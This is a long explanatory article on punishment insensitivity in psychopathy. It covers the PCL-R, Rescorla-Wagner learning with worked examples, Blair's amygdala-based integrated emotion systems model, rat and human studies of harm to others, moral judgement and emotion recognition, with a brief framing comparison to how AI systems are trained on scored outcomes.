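# Aversive learning, the amygdala and punishment insensitivity in psychopathy, and the comparison with AI training

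## Psychopathy and how people learn from bad outcomes

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Its classic description comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who wrote in the 1940s about patients he had observed in institutions. According to Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), Cleckley focused on emotional deficits (no nervousness, no remorse and an inability to love) behind a normal and often charming front, and he thought some people with these traits would never break the law.

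One family of theories attributes psychopathy to a problem with learning. Most children learn early that if they hit a playmate, the playmate cries or an adult gets angry. According to these theories, a future psychopath does not learn from these unpleasant results as other people do, because another person's distress does not act as a punishment, a threat does not produce fear in advance, or a loss does not stop behaviour that has been rewarded so far. The comparison with AI begins here because developers also train AI systems by scoring outcomes as better or worse, and those scores may or may not include anything like a victim's distress.

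### Who counts as psychopathic

Most research on adult offenders relies on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30. In Europe it is 25, according to *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (van Dongen, 2020).

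*Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions, lists in full how eighteen of the items divide into two factors. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal and affective traits, which are superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle, from boredom and irresponsibility to juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record. Factor 1 is worth up to 16 points and Factor 2 up to 20, while the other two items count only towards the total. Nobody can reach 30 on Factor 2 alone, but a man with 16 points on Factor 1 and 14 on Factor 2 would get the same label as a man with 10 and 20. A theory about missing guilt and empathy applies much better to the first man, which is why careful studies report the factors separately.

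Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the prevalence of psychopathy among adults in the general population at 1.2% using the PCL-R, and at 4.5% across all instruments, many of which are self-report questionnaires. Van Dongen gives 20 to 30% for prisoners. Psychopathic traits appear to vary continuously in the population, as Marsh notes in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013), and the cut-off is a convention rather than a boundary between separate kinds of people.

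Researchers mostly test male prisoners or students. High psychopathy scores are more common among male prisoners, and the files that the PCL-R requires already exist for them. Students are easy to recruit and can complete a questionnaire. Nero, Dressel and colleagues discuss why the two groups are hard to compare in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025). A prisoner's poor performance may result from life in an institution, and students' psychopathy scores are so low on average that a normal result among them is weak evidence about severe psychopathy.

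Clinicians do not diagnose psychopathy in children, and *Callous and Unemotional Traits as Precursors to the Development of Female Psychopathy* describes how even studying early signs raises worries about stigma. For children and adolescents, the term is callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, empathy and concern. These traits raise the risk of psychopathy in adulthood but do not guarantee it. Both main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, now include them as "limited prosocial emotions", which clinicians can add to a diagnosis of conduct disorder (serious and persistent rule-breaking or aggression).

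Parents and teachers usually supply the ratings, and they often disagree. In a Spanish clinic sample of about 50 boys, the correlation between parent and teacher ratings was only 0.28 on one standard inventory and 0.10 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement (Ivanova-Serokhvostova, Fanti and colleagues, 2024, *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*). When ratings disagree this much, some children will end up in the wrong group, which can hide a real difference between groups.

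### Four kinds of learning

Fear conditioning is learning that a neutral signal predicts something unpleasant. A patient whose palms sweat at the sound of the dentist's drill, before anything hurts, has learned that the sound predicts pain. Marsh similarly defines fear as the state that goes with expecting a bad outcome and that promotes avoidance and escape.

Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, tested this kind of learning in the laboratory. They showed undergraduates two striped patterns, eight times each, for eight seconds at a time. One pattern always came with a mild shock to the wrist, and the other never did. Each student had chosen a shock strength that was "uncomfortable though not painful". Learning is measured as the difference between a person's reactions to the two patterns, so someone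 who is jumpy all the time does not count as having learned.

In reward and punishment learning, people learn from the results of their own actions. A cook who gets good fish at one stall and bad fish at another goes back to the first. The outcome depends on the cook's choice, whereas the student in the shock experiment gets the shock whatever they do.

Passive avoidance is learning to withhold a response that brings punishment. For example, a driver who always stopped on the double yellow line outside the bakery might learn not to after two fines. The response also brings a reward, in this case good bread without a long walk from the car park, so the penalty has to outweigh the temptation. Experimenters reproduce this with a computer game in which pressing a button wins points for some pictures and loses points for others, so players have to learn not to press for the losing pictures.

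In reversal learning, the rewarded and punished options switch places after a person has learned which is which. For example, a shopper learns that the left-hand till moves faster, but then a trainee takes it over and the right-hand till becomes quicker. The measure is how many slow queues it takes before the shopper switches. The test is fair only if the shopper had learned the original difference, because otherwise there is nothing to unlearn.

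People can fail on the last two tasks for quite different reasons. They may not notice the loss, not feel it, or not connect it with their action. The term "punishment insensitivity" doesn't distinguish between these reasons, because it describes only a failure to reduce behaviour that has bad consequences. A more exact account of learning helps to separate them.

### The update rule

The usual starting point is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972:

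V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the outcome the learner expects, and r is the outcome that occurs. Their difference, r − V, is the prediction error. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share of the error is added to the old expectation. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V, so after each trial the expectation moves part of the way towards what happened.

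Suppose a learner hears a tone that may be followed by a shock. The outcome r is coded as 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, as in *Human Pavlovian fear conditioning conforms to probabilistic learning*. The learner starts out expecting no shock and has a learning rate of 0.5. A shock follows the first two tones but not the third.

| Trial | Outcome r | V before | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
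| 1 | 1 (shock) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 (shock) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 (no shock) | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second shock raises the learner's expectation half as much as the first did, because the learner already half expected it. On the third trial no shock comes, and the expectation drops by half, because the absence of an expected shock is also a surprise.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the same three trials give 0.2, 0.36 and 0.288. This learner learns the danger slowly and also unlearns it slowly. Substituting the rule into itself shows that the outcome k trials ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^(k − 1) in the present expectation. At α = 0.9, the last outcome has a weight of 0.9 and the one before it 0.09, so older outcomes hardly matter. At α = 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128 for the last three outcomes, and even the seventh outcome back still has a weight of about 0.05.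 *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) illustrates this with learning rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Neither extreme is best in every situation, because a high rate helps when the world has changed but hurts when the last outcome was a fluke.

A weak response to punishment can also come from low outcome sensitivity, the term modellers use for how strongly a gain or loss of a given size counts for the learner. Suppose a learner has α = 0.5 but a shock matters little to them, so r = 0.4. After one shock, their expectation is 0.2, the same as the slow learner's. It takes more shocks to tell the two apart. After ten in a row, the slow learner's expectation has reached 0.89 and is still rising towards 1, while the other learner's has levelled off at about 0.4.

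Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe a second formula, the softmax, which turns expectations into choices. For two options A and B, it gives the probability of choosing A as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β (beta) measures how reliably the person takes the option that looks better. If A looks better by 0.5, a person with β = 6 chooses it about 95% of the time and a person with β = 1 only 62%. The second person often picks the worse option despite having learned its value perfectly well.

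*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes the Rescorla–Wagner model as the cornerstone of modern theory in this area, but says it has crucial shortcomings. A well-known one is that V stays at zero once it has returned there, whereas a fear that has faded over many harmless trials can come back after a pause. The model works well enough for short experiments with points and shocks, and it makes disagreements about psychopathy easier to state.

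### The amygdala and its connections

The amygdala is a cluster of small nuclei deep in each temporal lobe. Its basolateral part receives sensory input and forms associations between signals and what follows them. In animals, damage to this part severely disrupts conditioned fear.

The basolateral amygdala is involved in learning about rewards as well as threats. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* (Wassum, 2022) reviews experiments, mostly in rodents, in which this region stores what a particular reward is and how much it is currently worth. An animal that has learned to press a lever for one kind of food will normally press less once that food has made it ill, but animals with basolateral damage keep pressing as before. When experimenters silenced the same region as the outcome arrived, animals made riskier choices, perhaps because they failed to register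 the punishment. If these findings carry over to people, a general fault in the basolateral amygdala should impair some reward learning as well as threat learning.

The central part of the amygdala is more involved in producing responses. Stimulating it makes an animal freeze, slows its heart and widens its pupils, and damage to it blocks fear reactions, according to *Freeze for action*, a review of freezing in animals and humans. Researchers also think this part helps with orienting, which means turning the eyes and attention towards something important. The human evidence on orienting concerns the amygdala as a whole rather than its central part specifically. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* cites work suggesting that the amygdala helps direct a viewer's gaze to the eyes in a face.

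The basolateral part of the amygdala has two-way connections with the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets and which writers on psychopathy often group with the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It also sends one-way signals to the striatum, deep in the brain. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge associate V in the update rule with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and the prediction error with activity in the ventral striatum, the region most strongly linked to prediction errors when they pooled 93 brain-imaging studies. Learning from a bad outcome therefore depends on several regions, and poor learning alone does not show which one is impaired. Whether the amygdala is impaired in psychopathy is still disputed. Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, measured more amygdala activity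 in psychopathic people, whereas the usual theory predicts less.

### What the instruments pick up

Skin conductance measures sweating. Two electrodes on the fingers record how easily a weak current passes, and the reading rises within seconds when a person becomes aroused, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant. Sevenster and colleagues therefore treat it as a non-specific sign of anticipation. A flat reading before a shock could mean that the person is unafraid or does not expect the shock.

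The startle response tracks fear more closely than skin conductance does. The experimenter plays a very short burst of loud noise through headphones and records the blink with electrodes below the eye. People blink harder when they expect something unpleasant, and the experimenter measures the size of that increase. According to *Using Translational Models of Fear Conditioning to Uncover Sex-Linked Factors*, the startle reflex also has a direct neural pathway to the amygdala and works much the same way in other mammals, whereas skin conductance has no solid counterpart in animal studies.

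Skin conductance and the startle blink can give different results. Sevenster and colleagues gave one group patterns that were easy to tell apart and another group patterns that were nearly identical, so the second group never worked out which one brought the shock. Skin conductance differed between the patterns only in the first group, but the blink differed in both. The groups were small (16 and 18 people), the difference between them in skin conductance fell just short of statistical significance, and the startle effect in the first group was clear only in the early trials. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a missing skin response as proof that someone feels no fear.

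Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, which has different magnetic properties that the scanner can map. As *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* explains, the signal correlates with neural activity and lags it by seconds. A scan can show that a region was more active during one kind of trial than another, but not that the person needed that region for the task.

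### Harm that falls on someone else

In all the examples so far, the bad outcome happens to the learner, who gets the shock or pays the fine. Harming another person is different because it often benefits the learner. A child who snatches a toy gets the toy. If that outcome has r = 1, the update rule raises the value of snatching each time. If the other child's crying also counts, at −0.4 say, r is still 0.6 and snatching remains worth doing. Only when the unpleasant part outweighs the toy, at −1.5 for instance, does V fall below zero, so that the child learns to avoid snatching. In James Blair's theory, the unpleasant part comes mainly from the victim's distress, while older accounts rely on the child's fear of punishment. Which signals must a learner receive to learn to avoid harming others?

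## Blair's integrated emotion systems model

James Blair, a British psychologist, based his first explanation of psychopathy on the way animals fight. In several social species, the winning animal stops attacking when the loser shows a sign of submission. In the early 1990s Blair proposed that people have a similar mechanism that responds to a victim's distress, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. He used it to explain psychopathy in 1995. In his account, a child with a working mechanism feels an urge to stop whenever someone he is hurting starts to cry, and after this has happened enough times, the thought of hitting also makes him want to hold back. A child without the mechanism keeps hitting and never learns to hold back at the thought of it.

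Ten years later, *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compared this idea with three rival explanations: problems in the frontal lobes, a weak fear of punishment (the fear hypothesis), and a failure to notice information outside one's current goal (the response modulation hypothesis). By then Blair and his co-authors were ready to abandon the violence inhibition mechanism, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Psychopath*, their book of the same year. The mechanism could not account for the findings behind the fear and response modulation hypotheses. It responds to other people's distress, so it could not explain why psychopathic offenders seemed to learn poorly about threats to themselves, such as an electric shock, or why they kept pursuing rewards as their losses mounted.

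The replacement, the integrated emotion systems model, attributes psychopathy to weak learning in the amygdala, which normally links an object or an act with the pleasant or unpleasant thing that follows. Blair calls this stimulus-reinforcement learning. A victim's distress is now one of many unpleasant outcomes, along with shocks and lost points. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, Blair (2003) pointed to the amygdala because it takes part in fear conditioning, in learning from the results of one's own actions and in the response to fearful and sad faces. Psychopathic people appeared to have trouble with all three, so a single fault might explain all of these problems.

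The wider theory makes more predictions than the old one, but it also allows for some amygdala functions to be spared. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, accepts that some abilities that seem to involve the amygdala are normal in psychopathy, such as judging what someone feels from a picture of their eyes. A normal result on an amygdala task is therefore much weaker evidence against the theory.

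Later versions of the model included more brain regions. In the 2007 paper, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents how good or bad an expected outcome would be. In the 2010s, Blair added the striatum and its prediction errors. A fault in the striatum should impair learning from rewards as well as punishments. So far, researchers have consistently found weak reward processing only in adolescents with clinically significant antisocial behaviour, not in adults with psychopathy.

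### From the victim's tears to the next temptation

Suppose a four-year-old boy pulls a toy out of a girl's hands and she starts to cry. Blair's theory explains in four steps what the boy learns.

1. The boy sees and hears the girl's distress, and his amygdala produces an unpleasant reaction. He does not have to learn this reaction, because Blair assumes that healthy people are predisposed to find distress in others aversive.
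2. His amygdala links that reaction to what he has just done. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, treats the linking as Hebbian, which means that connections grow stronger between nerve cells that are active at the same time.
3. The next day he sees another child with a toy and thinks of grabbing it. The thought now sets off some of the unpleasant reaction before he has moved.
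4. His amygdala passes this expectation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and other systems use it to choose between grabbing the toy and leaving it alone.

Adults usually help with the second step. They tend to point to the victim when a child hurts someone ("look, you've made her cry"), but to the rule when a child breaks etiquette. Pointing to the victim works only if the victim's distress bothers the child. Blair cites evidence that parents' efforts have less influence on people with psychopathy, and Marsh reports that among children with callous-unemotional traits, the severity of bad behaviour has little to do with the quality of parenting.

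The amygdala also sends signals back to the parts of the cortex that process faces, so a boy who reacts strongly to the girl's tears pays more attention to them. A boy who reacts weakly may look away sooner and learn even less.

The chain can break at more than one step. Blair (2006) argues in *The emergence of psychopathy* that genetic anomalies reduce the salience of punishment information, which would weaken the first step. The boy hears the crying, but it hardly troubles him. Or the crying might trouble him, but his amygdala might form the link too slowly, or the expectation might form but have little effect on his choice. In 2007 Blair thought that the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were probably both impaired. He acknowledged that brain scans could not settle the matter, because the prefrontal region might be less active only because the amygdala was sending it less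 input.

### A worked example

Give the toy a value of +1 to the boy and the girl's crying a value of −2w, where w is the strength of his reaction to distress. Each grab then has the outcome

r = 1 − 2w

The outcome r is −1 for a boy with w = 1 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a boy with w = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting expectation of 0, the update rule then gives the value each boy learns to put on grabbing.

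| Grabs so far | V at w = 1 | V at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 0.525 |
| Very many | −1 | 0.6 |

One boy has learned to avoid grabbing and the other to grab again, although the toy and the tears were the same for both. This difference doesn't require either boy to have any particular attitude to rules. The learned value of grabbing changes sign at w = 0.5, where the effect of the tears exactly cancels the reward of the toy. If leaving the toy alone is worth 0, applying the softmax formula with β = 2 to the final values gives the first boy a 12% chance of grabbing and the second a 77% chance.

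Slow linking has a different effect from a weak reaction. Suppose a third boy has w = 1, so the tears trouble him fully, but he learns about the tears and the toy separately, with a learning rate of 0.05 for the tears and 0.5 for the toy. Grabbing attracts him for a long time because he learns how nice toys are almost at once. The value he gives to grabbing is still slightly above zero after 13 grabs and falls below zero after the 14th. For the boy with w = 0.2, it stays above zero however many children he makes cry.

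The example also shows that the theory works only if the fault weakens punishment more than reward. If a weak amygdala dulled the pleasure of the toy as much as the unpleasantness of the tears, the outcome would be w(1 − 2), or −w. At w = 0.2 that is −0.2, so the boy would still learn to avoid grabbing, only less firmly. Reduced salience of punishment would produce the required imbalance, but Blair's own 2008 paper, *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describes the amygdala as critical for associations based on reward as well as punishment, which agrees with the animal experiments that Wassum reviewed. Psychopathic people do seem to have the imbalance. Marsh concludes that their excitement at the prospect of a reward is intact or even heightened. It is harder to explain why a fault in the amygdala would spare reward.

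### Why goal-directed aggression in particular

Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an outburst in response to a threat or frustration (such as road rage), from instrumental aggression, which is a means to an end (such as a mugging). Many psychiatric and neurological conditions raise the risk of reactive aggression. Blair argues that psychopathy is unusual because it also raises the risk of instrumental aggression.

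The theory explains this because instrumental aggression depends on what the aggressor expects to gain. A mugger wants the wallet, and the victim's terror is a reason not to take it. If that reason carries little weight, mugging will seem worthwhile more often. A driver who leaps out of his car in a fury has not considered the consequences, so giving little weight to the victim's distress makes less difference to what he does. The boy with w = 0.2 does not enjoy making the girl cry, and would slightly prefer that she didn't. The model therefore predicts indifference to victims, and hurting people for pleasure would need a further explanation.

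In Blair's model, a person also needs a reason to commit a crime. Blair points out that the emotional side of psychopathy is unrelated to social class, while the full pattern, including the antisocial behaviour, is less common among people who are better off. In his view, poverty supplies a motive, because a person with plenty of money has less to gain from robbery, but it does not cause the emotional fault.

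Van der Gronde, Kempes and colleagues (2014), in *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, reviewed the biology of violent crime and suggested that poor frontal control may explain reactive aggression, while Blair's model may explain instrumental aggression. In scans they describe, murderers who had killed in a burst of emotion used less glucose in the prefrontal cortex than ordinary people did, which fits the first explanation. Those who had planned their killings looked normal there, but this is weak support for Blair's model because it does not show that they had a faulty amygdala. Psychopathy also raises the risk of reactive aggression, which indifference to victims does not explain by itself. Marsh links the anger of psychopathic people mostly to frustrated goals.

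### Can another's distress teach?

The theory assumes that harm to someone else can punish the one who causes it. The oldest evidence comes from Church's (1959) *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, which measured how much rats slowed down at pressing a bar while another rat was in pain. Church had first trained the rats to press the bar for food, according to Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy*. They slowed at first but soon got used to the other rat's pain. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been shocked for 30 seconds. After that, these rats slowed dramatically when another rat was in pain, and the effect had faded but was still present ten days later. Rats that received shocks unconnected with another's pain slowed less.

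Church found that rats pressed less for food while another rat was in pain, which is different from finding that they learned their own pressing caused the pain. His experiment is therefore not the proof it is reputed to be that rats will give up food rather than hurt a neighbour. The rats that slowed most had previously been shocked themselves after hearing a neighbour's cries, so ordinary fear conditioning would produce the same result. Two later experiments in *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* also found evidence for conditioning, and for sensitisation, in which an animal reacts more strongly to disturbances in general, but no clear evidence that the rats were concerned about each other.

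Blair's model requires only that rats and children find others' distress unpleasant, not that they be altruistic. The source of the unpleasantness matters, though. If children learn to dislike crying partly because it has accompanied their own pain or fear, then a child who feels little fear for himself will also find others' distress less unpleasant, and the two problems will have the same origin.

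Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) tested the premise much better in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*. Rats could press either of two levers for sugar pellets. Once a rat preferred one, the experimenters made that lever also shock a rat next door. Male and female rats switched away from it, whether the neighbour was familiar or a stranger, and the switch depended on their presses causing the shock. Rats that had experienced shocks themselves switched more, so Church's result was not entirely misleading.

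The rats stopped avoiding harm when the harmful lever delivered three pellets and the harmless one only one. The formula from the toy example gives the same result. With w = 1 and one pellet from each lever, the harmful lever is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the harmless one 1. With three pellets, the harmful lever is worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the harmless one. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why a healthy response to distress does not guarantee good behaviour when the reward is big enough.

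A 2025 review, *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describes a follow-up by Hess and colleagues in which rats had to sacrifice even more to spare a neighbour. One lever gave food and shocked the neighbour, and the other did neither. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks for food than males did. The reviewers call results from this kind of experiment promising but note that the method is recent.

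Experiments on people have used points and mild pain as outcomes. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked volunteers to work out which symbols were most likely to win a reward. In some rounds the reward went to the volunteer, in others to another person or to nobody. Volunteers learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire learned faster for the other person. The prediction error in the update rule can therefore come from someone else's outcome.

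Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues came closer to Blair's subject in *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness* (2020). They had 96 men learn which choices would avoid painful stimulation, either for themselves or for another person. The men chose better when the other person would receive the pain. The modelling suggested that they were more sensitive to differences in value between the options when choosing for the other person, and this sensitivity was higher in men with more empathic traits. The result is striking because most theories of learning would predict that people take most care to avoid their own pain. However, people in a laboratory know that they are being watched, and these men didn't have to give up anything to protect a stranger.

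These experiments support the premise better than they support the amygdala's role in it. Lockwood and colleagues found the prediction errors for other people's rewards in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Lengersdorff and colleagues emphasised the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* reports that switching off part of the anterior cingulate reduced the rats' avoidance of harm but left them able to adapt their behaviour in other ways. The amygdala might still provide the unpleasant feeling that these other regions use. Blair's evidence for this is that people and other primates learn to avoid things that have made someone else look afraid, and that they rely on the amygdala to do so.

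### Moral rules and conventional rules

Blair also used his theory to make a prediction about moral judgement. For Blair, moral rules forbid acts that harm someone, such as hitting. Conventional rules keep behaviour uniform, such as a rule against talking in class. To test whether people distinguish between them, researchers ask whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Young children usually answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. They can make this distinction from about 39 months, and researchers have found it in different cultures.

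According to Blair, children make the distinction because hitting makes the victim cry whatever the teacher has said, while talking in class upsets nobody once the rule against it is gone. He rejects the earlier view that the distinction depends on abstract reasoning, because children with autism make it despite pronounced difficulties with planning and control, and psychopathic people do poorly at it although their abstract reasoning is intact. If he is right, someone who never learned from victims' distress should treat hitting as forbidden only because an authority says so.

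In his 1995 experiment, psychopathic offenders did distinguish less than other people between moral transgressions, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. The theory had suggested that they would treat hitting like talking in class, as acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. But *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical article on whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do, points out that Blair's small sample tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. One possible reason is that people locked in an institution want to seem reformed, and condemning everything is a safe way to do it. In that case the result reflects the setting more than their moral understanding.

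In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to address this problem by giving 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, which made strategic answers harder. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told moral from conventional wrongs, though some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped explain performance, as did IQ. This result deserves more weight than Blair's because the sample was much larger and the method better. Given this result, there is little reason to think that psychopathic people in general cannot recognise a moral wrong.

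Studies using other tests of moral judgement point to a small difference at most. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others asked which reasons matter most in deciding a moral question. None of these tests is the moral/conventional task, so the analysis cannot directly confirm or overturn Blair's finding. Overall, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03. That gap just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that the true correlation may be lower than 0.14.

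A second, smaller analysis looked at what people say they care about when they judge an action. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26), as Blair would predict. They also gave less weight to fairness, purity and authority, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.17, and Marshall and colleagues could not show that the correlation for harm was stronger than the others. Blair's theory about victims' distress does not obviously explain why someone would care less about purity.

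This counts against the theory's claim that people need to learn from distress in order to tell moral from conventional rules. A boy who is unmoved by tears can still remember that adults talk about the victim when someone breaks a moral rule and about the rule itself when someone breaks a conventional one, and he can give the right answer years later. The same evidence counts much less against the claim about behaviour, because in the toy example V, the value of grabbing to the boy, can be positive even if he knows that grabbing is wrong. Blair says that his model explains how a person comes to regard an act as bad and to be avoided, and that regarding it as immoral must involve something more.

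Some studies have measured people's moral judgments separately from what they say they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered two questions about each moral dilemma: whether it was acceptable to do something harmful for a greater benefit, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, particularly the emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is what one would expect if psychopathy affects the value people attach to an act more than what they know about it, though findings from students answering questions about hypothetical deaths may not apply to violent offenders.

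*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits were more strongly related to judgements about frightening people than to judgements about injuring them. Participants with more of these traits expected frightening remarks to affect them differently, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the link between the traits and how acceptable they found making such remarks to others. That last result was only just significant (p = 0.044), and participants gave all their answers at one time, so the study cannot establish which came first. If the result holds up, people may judge how bad it is to frighten someone partly by how frightened they would be themselves.

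## Responses to other people's fear, sadness and pain

Blair's theory starts with an unpleasant reaction to someone else's distress, so the most direct test is to show people distress and measure their physical reactions. Blair (1997), in *The Psychopathic Individual*, reported such a test on 36 prisoners, half of them psychopathic according to the PCL-R. The prisoners viewed slides showing distress, threats or neutral content while electrodes recorded their skin conductance. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to distress, but the groups did not differ in their reactions to threats or neutral slides.

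The similar reactions to threats rule out the explanation that psychopathic people simply sweat less. They also fit the violence inhibition mechanism, which Blair still held at the time, somewhat better than the wider model that replaced it. If a weak amygdala blunts learning about unpleasant things in general, it might also be expected to weaken reactions to pictures of threats. This is only weak evidence against the wider model, because looking at a threatening picture is different from learning that a shock is coming. The groups also had only 18 people each, which gives an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is nearly a full standard deviation.

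In 2000, Levenston and colleagues found a similar pattern in the startle blink. Non-psychopathic participants blinked harder at a sudden noise while looking at pictures of victims than while looking at neutral pictures. Psychopathic participants blinked more weakly during the victim pictures than during neutral ones, as people normally do during pleasant pictures.

Two larger and more recent experiments with faces found no such difference. In *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2022) showed 88 imprisoned men six-second videos of actors whose faces stayed neutral or changed to show anger, disgust, fear, sadness or joy. Neither the men's total PCL-R scores nor their Factor 1 scores were related to their skin conductance or to how much their hearts slowed. In *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to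 the emotional expressions of others*, Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) recorded the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown in 261 men, 80 of whom had high psychopathy scores. People tend to copy the expressions they see, very slightly and within a second. The highly psychopathic men did this about as much as the less psychopathic offenders and the non-offenders.

These null results are weaker evidence than the sample sizes suggest. Deming's prisoners as a group sweated about as much at emotional faces as at neutral ones (0.26 against 0.25 on the scale used), and Künecke's men as a group frowned no more at sad or angry faces than at neutral ones. If an actor's sad face produces no response in anyone, the test cannot show a weaker response in psychopathic men. Künecke and colleagues also left out fearful faces, because the frown muscle does not respond to them reliably.

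Psychopathic people may differ from others only when the distress they see is stronger. Deming and colleagues cite two older experiments in which psychopathic people reacted less when they watched someone else receive electric shocks. They also cite four studies of pupil size, which increases with arousal. Two found a weaker response to emotional faces, and two found no difference. There is therefore some evidence for a weak bodily reaction to distress, but it comes from few experiments, and the most direct one is nearly thirty years old.

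### Recognising a frightened face

Many more researchers have asked people to name the emotion in a photograph. This tests Blair's theory less directly, because a boy may know that a girl is frightened and not mind. But if he doesn't notice that she is frightened, he can't learn anything from her fear.

In 2008 Marsh and Blair pooled 20 studies of antisocial people and found that they had particular trouble recognising fear. This was not only because fearful faces are hard for everyone to recognise, and Marsh and Blair suspected that a problem in the amygdala was the cause. Most antisocial people are not psychopathic, however, and Künecke and colleagues point out that the same analysis found no difference between antisocial people with psychopathy and those without it. On that evidence, poor fear recognition is associated with antisocial behaviour in general rather than with psychopathy in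 particular.

Later analyses focused on psychopathy and found a broader problem. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) pooled 22 studies with 1,387 participants. Künecke and colleagues describe the deficits it found as weak, and as affecting happy faces as well as fearful and sad ones. *Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) pooled 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found deficits for several emotions, in both faces and voices, among adults and young people.

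Some of this fits Blair's model, which also treats a happy face as a reward that people learn from. But the more emotions are affected, the weaker the evidence for a problem specific to distress, because people who were inattentive or bored with the task would also do worse on every emotion.

*The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), the newest analysis of adults, combined 13 studies and found that highly psychopathic people were worse than comparison groups at recognizing facial emotions, by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). An average member of the psychopathic group would score at about the 41st percentile of the comparison group. The analysis pooled all six basic emotions, so it cannot show whether the deficit is greater for fear than for the others.

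Results vary much more between studies than that average suggests. The same review describes an experiment by Barwiński on 78 male offenders, in which those with low psychopathy scores named 71% of expressions correctly, those with moderate scores 60% and those with high scores 50%. Glass and Newman, in *Recognition of facial affect in psychopathic offenders*, also expected a deficit, but they found no difference between 50 offenders with PCL-R scores of at least 30 and 61 with scores of 20 or below.

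Deming's prisoners showed none either, but they got about 90% of the expressions right and 96% of the fearful ones, so there was little room for differences between them. Fear may have been so easy to recognise because the answer options did not include surprise, which people often confuse with it.

The differences are clearest when researchers compare adolescents with conduct disorder who have many psychopathic traits with those who have few. This comparison is useful because both groups behave badly. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* reports that boys with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising fear (r = 0.34), sadness (r = 0.37) and surprise (r = 0.31), all medium-sized effects. *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects* reports a large difference in the same comparison among girls, but only for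 sadness (r = 0.53). The statistics imply that this comparison involved only about 30 girls.

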